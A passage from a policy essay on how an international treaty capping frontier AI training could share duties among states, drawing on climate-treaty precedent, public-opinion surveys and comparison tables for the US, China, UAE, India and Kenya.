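Students in these games know the target and the odds, whereas governments disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which model would be the first to do so. After each round, students also see what everyone paid, but a government can hide a training run.

Two other differences between the game and a treaty affect whether states would sign. States can refuse to join a treaty, whereas players could not leave the game. A player in Magdeburg who paid less than the others gained only the money saved, but a state that keeps training after its rivals stop may take the lead. A game closer to frontier AI would give a prize to the player who contributed least, which would probably make cooperation harder.

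Evidence from real negotiators is limited. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment in which climate negotiators played a simple game unrelated to climate change. They disliked unequal outcomes, and the strength of that dislike did not differ significantly between regions. If that holds more widely, climate talks stall more because of what governments want than because their delegates feel differently about fairness. The arithmetic of the Magdeburg game also doesn't depend on the players being students, since any state that gets nothing from an equal rule has no reason to sign it.

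### Who should pay, according to voters

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of invented climate agreements and asked which they preferred. They varied the features of each agreement at random, so they could measure how much each one changed support. (They published the study in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*.)

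Cost mattered most to respondents, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income cut support by 10 percentage points. The number of participating countries mattered next most. Compared with an agreement among 20 countries, one among 80 was 9 points more popular and one among 160 was 15 points more popular. The least popular way of sharing costs was "only rich countries pay", which did 5 to 7 points worse than the alternatives. One alternative, that rich countries should pay more than poor ones, is close to the original idea of CBDR. Respondents accepted unequal shares but wanted every country to contribute something, much as the Senate did in the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

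According to *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), good design raised American support for a hypothetical agreement from 29 to 47 per cent, still short of a majority.

All four countries are rich. Carlsson and colleagues gave the same survey to 909 Americans and 1,264 Chinese city-dwellers in late 2009. Respondents chose between four rules for sharing the cost of a 60 per cent cut in emissions, and saw roughly what share each rule would give to groups of similar countries.

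| Rule | Group including the United States | Group including China |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% |
| Income | 47% | 29% |
| Equal emissions per person | 55% | 38% |
| Historical emissions | 67% | 18% |

Americans liked the current-emissions rule best. The Chinese liked it least and preferred historical emissions. Each public's favourite was the rule that cost its own country least, and the Chinese held their preferences more strongly. (The Chinese sample came from four cities and had an unusually high share of graduates.)

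A later survey of more than 3,400 people in China, Germany and the United States gives more reason for hope. Respondents in all three countries ranked general principles in the same order, with accountability first and capability second. The two results may be compatible, since people can agree on a principle and still disagree once they see what it would cost.

Dividing AI costs according to notable models instead of computing power would lower the American share and more than double China's. If governments behave like Carlsson's respondents, the United States will consider notable models the fairer measure, and China will prefer computing power.

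India is a useful case because it would probably receive help under an AI agreement. *Climate Action from Abroad* (Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley, 2024) reports paired survey experiments on climate aid in India and the United States. Indians preferred aid with fewer conditions but more monitoring, and Americans also valued monitoring. Indians were also more willing to accept aid that other developing countries had accepted. Recipients of help under an AI agreement may therefore not resent inspection, although checking how a government spends a grant is much less intrusive than inspecting its data centres.

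Governments can fail to act on a policy even when public support for it is wide. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and found strong majorities for a global carbon price that would fund an equal payment to every person on Earth. Three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it even when they understood what it would cost them, yet no such scheme exists. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, found that support for global policies fell only slightly when fewer countries took part, a much weaker effect than Bechtel and Scheve found.

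### What the public thinks of AI agreements

Americans seem more willing to restrain AI than their government is. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of the 1,741 registered voters polled in February 2026 chose safety rules, even at the risk of losing the lead in AI. In a University of Maryland survey, 74 per cent favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

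Lighter duties for China would be much harder to defend to American voters. In June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026). Another 18 per cent called the two equal and a third weren't sure. A senator who argued that China should get an extra allowance because it is behind would face many voters who think the United States is behind. An older poll by the campaign group America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of respondents did not trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

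Chip sales look even less popular. Seven in ten Americans wanted to stop US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026). American voters would therefore probably oppose chip sales, the concession that would make an equal ceiling most valuable to Beijing.

The best international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Overall, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but the preference was modest in India and not statistically clear in China. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. The Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear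 preference, so public demand for international rules is weakest in the two countries that an agreement most needs.

The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so people's views on training limits could differ. Neither this study nor the American polls included questions about unequal duties. A drafter could ask about them fairly cheaply by using Bechtel and Scheve's method in the United States, China and India. The invented agreements would vary in who has to respect the ceiling, who pays and whether chip sales continue. The answers would show which concession is hardest to defend at home, though they wouldn't predict a government's vote.

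### Why unequal duties might bring states in

The climate regime is the best real-world evidence that differentiation attracts members, since most parties to the Kyoto Protocol joined without an emissions target. Those states promised little. The membership of states with lighter obligations would matter more in an AI agreement with a common floor, because accepting the floor would bar them from hosting dangerous training runs for others.

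CBDR also helps governments sign without admitting inferiority, as the 2014 wording on national circumstances and China's 2025 decision at the World Trade Organization both suggest. A Chinese government that accepted the same training ceiling as the United States could likewise present its payments or late start as recognition of its circumstances. This framing matters because a government has to defend a treaty to its own officials and public.

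Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) give another reason to include states far from the frontier. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, they argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres that train advanced models, and India's national programme had already built 18 supercomputers. Their developers could adapt powerful open models in dangerous ways. Some also supply the workers whose ratings of AI answers help to train models.

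Abungu and colleagues also argue from past treaties that the narratives developing countries adopt can change international rules. In climate talks the narrative was that moving to low-carbon energy would hinder growth, and in patent disputes it was that public health came first. They then ask what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development.

A coalition with enough influence to improve an agreement could also weaken it, and in climate talks the growth argument mostly served to keep duties light. Past treaties also don't show how much influence these countries would have over an agreement that depends on chips they don't make. But the analogy does support involving them early, before the belief that limits on frontier AI mean poverty becomes their common position.

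### Why the charge could survive

Differentiation hasn't ended distrust in the climate regime. Thirty-four years after Rio, governments in Antalya were still arguing over historical responsibility and who should pay. CBDR may have secured the participation that made the regime possible, but a state can take part in an agreement for decades while accusing those who drafted it of bad faith.

The more immediate obstacle is that lighter treaty duties don't remove export controls. According to the World Internet Conference paper, export controls and "technological blockades" reduce countries' ability and willingness to take part in global AI safety governance. If Beijing shares this view, a softer reporting rule won't change it.

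A special class for capable states would look like a penalty for catching up. Even if the ceiling were set below the leader's present level, China could object that the leader had already had years of unrestricted training.

These objections have less force for states far from the frontier, whose complaints are mostly about money, access and a vote. For China, equal terms are the most likely to answer the charge of containment: the same ceiling, the same inspections and the same say in revising both. Unequal duties could then help with presentation and cost.

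### Four kinds of "developing" state

A single class for developing countries would also contain states with little in common. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, compare countries by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation. The result is four types:

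- **Development-first** states, including most members of the African Union, use AI policy mainly to serve growth.
- **Rule-balancing** states, such as those in the South-East Asian group ASEAN, adapt outside rules on safety and compliance.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** states, including India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, want control over their own technology and rules.
- **External-embedding** states, such as Pacific and Caribbean islands, work mostly within frameworks that regional or international bodies provide.

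Under a climate-style list, Fiji and the Emirates could have the same light duties. Fiji is unlikely ever to host a frontier training run, while the Emirates could pay for the buildings and chips needed for one. Cai and Guan treat China as one of the advanced powers, alongside the United States and the EU, rather than as part of the global South. The two scholars' classification doesn't bind Beijing, but it shows that the idea is acceptable in a Chinese policy institute.

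Their four types still aren't suitable as treaty classes. India and the Emirates share a type because both seek autonomy, yet India has far more poor people and a much stronger claim to financial help. Counts of data centres can mislead too. Cai and Guan cite a directory that lists 4,438 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. A treaty that sorted states by these counts would give Germany heavier duties than China. Income remains a better guide to which states need money, and large-scale computing capacity to which need frequent inspection.

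Cai and Guan think it is easy to get developing countries to sign and much harder to equip them to evaluate models or obtain computing power. A drafter who measured success by the number of signatures could miss this.

### Five states under three agreements

The same five states would react quite differently to a fixed list, self-chosen pledges and a common threshold. The objections in the tables are predictions, based on what each government has said or stands to lose.

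Suppose first that a fixed list names the United States and China. These two states accept a training ceiling and inspections, and every other state only has to submit an annual report.

| State | What it would owe | Likely main objection | Could a dangerous project escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ceiling and inspections | Exempt states could host its rivals | Yes, by moving abroad |
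| China | Ceiling and inspections | The list puts it in the top class but promises no chips | Yes, by moving abroad |
| United Arab Emirates | Annual report | It could join the list as it builds more | Yes, as a wealthy host |
| India | Annual report | It could lose its freedom just as its industry grows | Yes, if a developer obtained enough chips |
| Kenya | Annual report | It gets no money, access or vote | Only if a foreign company built a large site there |

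The list restrains today's frontier developers in their home countries, but they could move to countries that aren't on it. The United Arab Emirates would be the most serious gap, although its government would have one of the easiest decisions about whether to sign.

Under self-chosen pledges, each state has to file something but decides what it says.

| State | What it would owe | Likely main objection | Could a dangerous project escape? |
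|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Perhaps outside audits of its developers | Any new global structure | Yes |
| China | Perhaps registration and labelling rules | Outsiders comparing its pledge with others | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Perhaps security rules for data centres | Reports that expose its customers | Yes |
| India | Perhaps rules on consumer harm | Pressure to promise more later | Yes |
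| Kenya | Perhaps a national strategy, if donors pay | No guaranteed money | Only if a foreign company built a large site there |

This is the easiest text to sign, and it stops almost nothing.

A common threshold would set one ceiling and the same inspection rules for every state. In this example, it binds the United States immediately and all other states after 60 days.

| State | What it would owe | Likely main objection | Could a dangerous project escape? |
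|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ceiling at once, with foreign inspectors | China might cheat, and the American lead would shrink | Only in secret |
| China | The same ceiling after 60 days | It lacks chips, and the leader keeps its old models | In secret or during the 60 days |
| United Arab Emirates | The same ceiling after 60 days | It loses foreign training business | During the 60 days, through a foreign developer |
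| India | The same ceiling after 60 days | Others decide how large its models may be | Only with a large hidden site or a rushed run |
| Kenya | The same ceiling, with help for reports | It has little say and needs money | Very unlikely |

The benefit of the 60-day delay doesn't justify its risk. With a three-month lag and the current doubling time, China would finish the period at about four-fifths of the level where the leader stopped, which is too low to satisfy a government that fears second place. The delay might also give an American developer enough time to rush a training run through a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The drafter would do better to drop the delay for the ceiling and keep it for reports and national laws.

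Without the delay, the common threshold gives states the fewest ways to avoid it but draws the strongest objections from the United States and China. Both will fear stopping before the other does. The entry-into-force clause can address this fear more directly than differentiation can. Kyoto tied entry into force partly to shares of emissions, and an AI agreement could use shares of large-scale computing power. Since the United States has about 75 per cent and China about 15, any requirement above 85 per cent could be met only if both joined.

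The ceiling could then apply provisionally once both governments had signed, without waiting for full ratification. Either government could still delay everything by refusing to sign. The percentages count only known clusters. A wealthy host with 2 per cent of the world's capacity could stay out without blocking the agreement, so the parties would have to influence that host through the duties they place on their own developers and chip companies.
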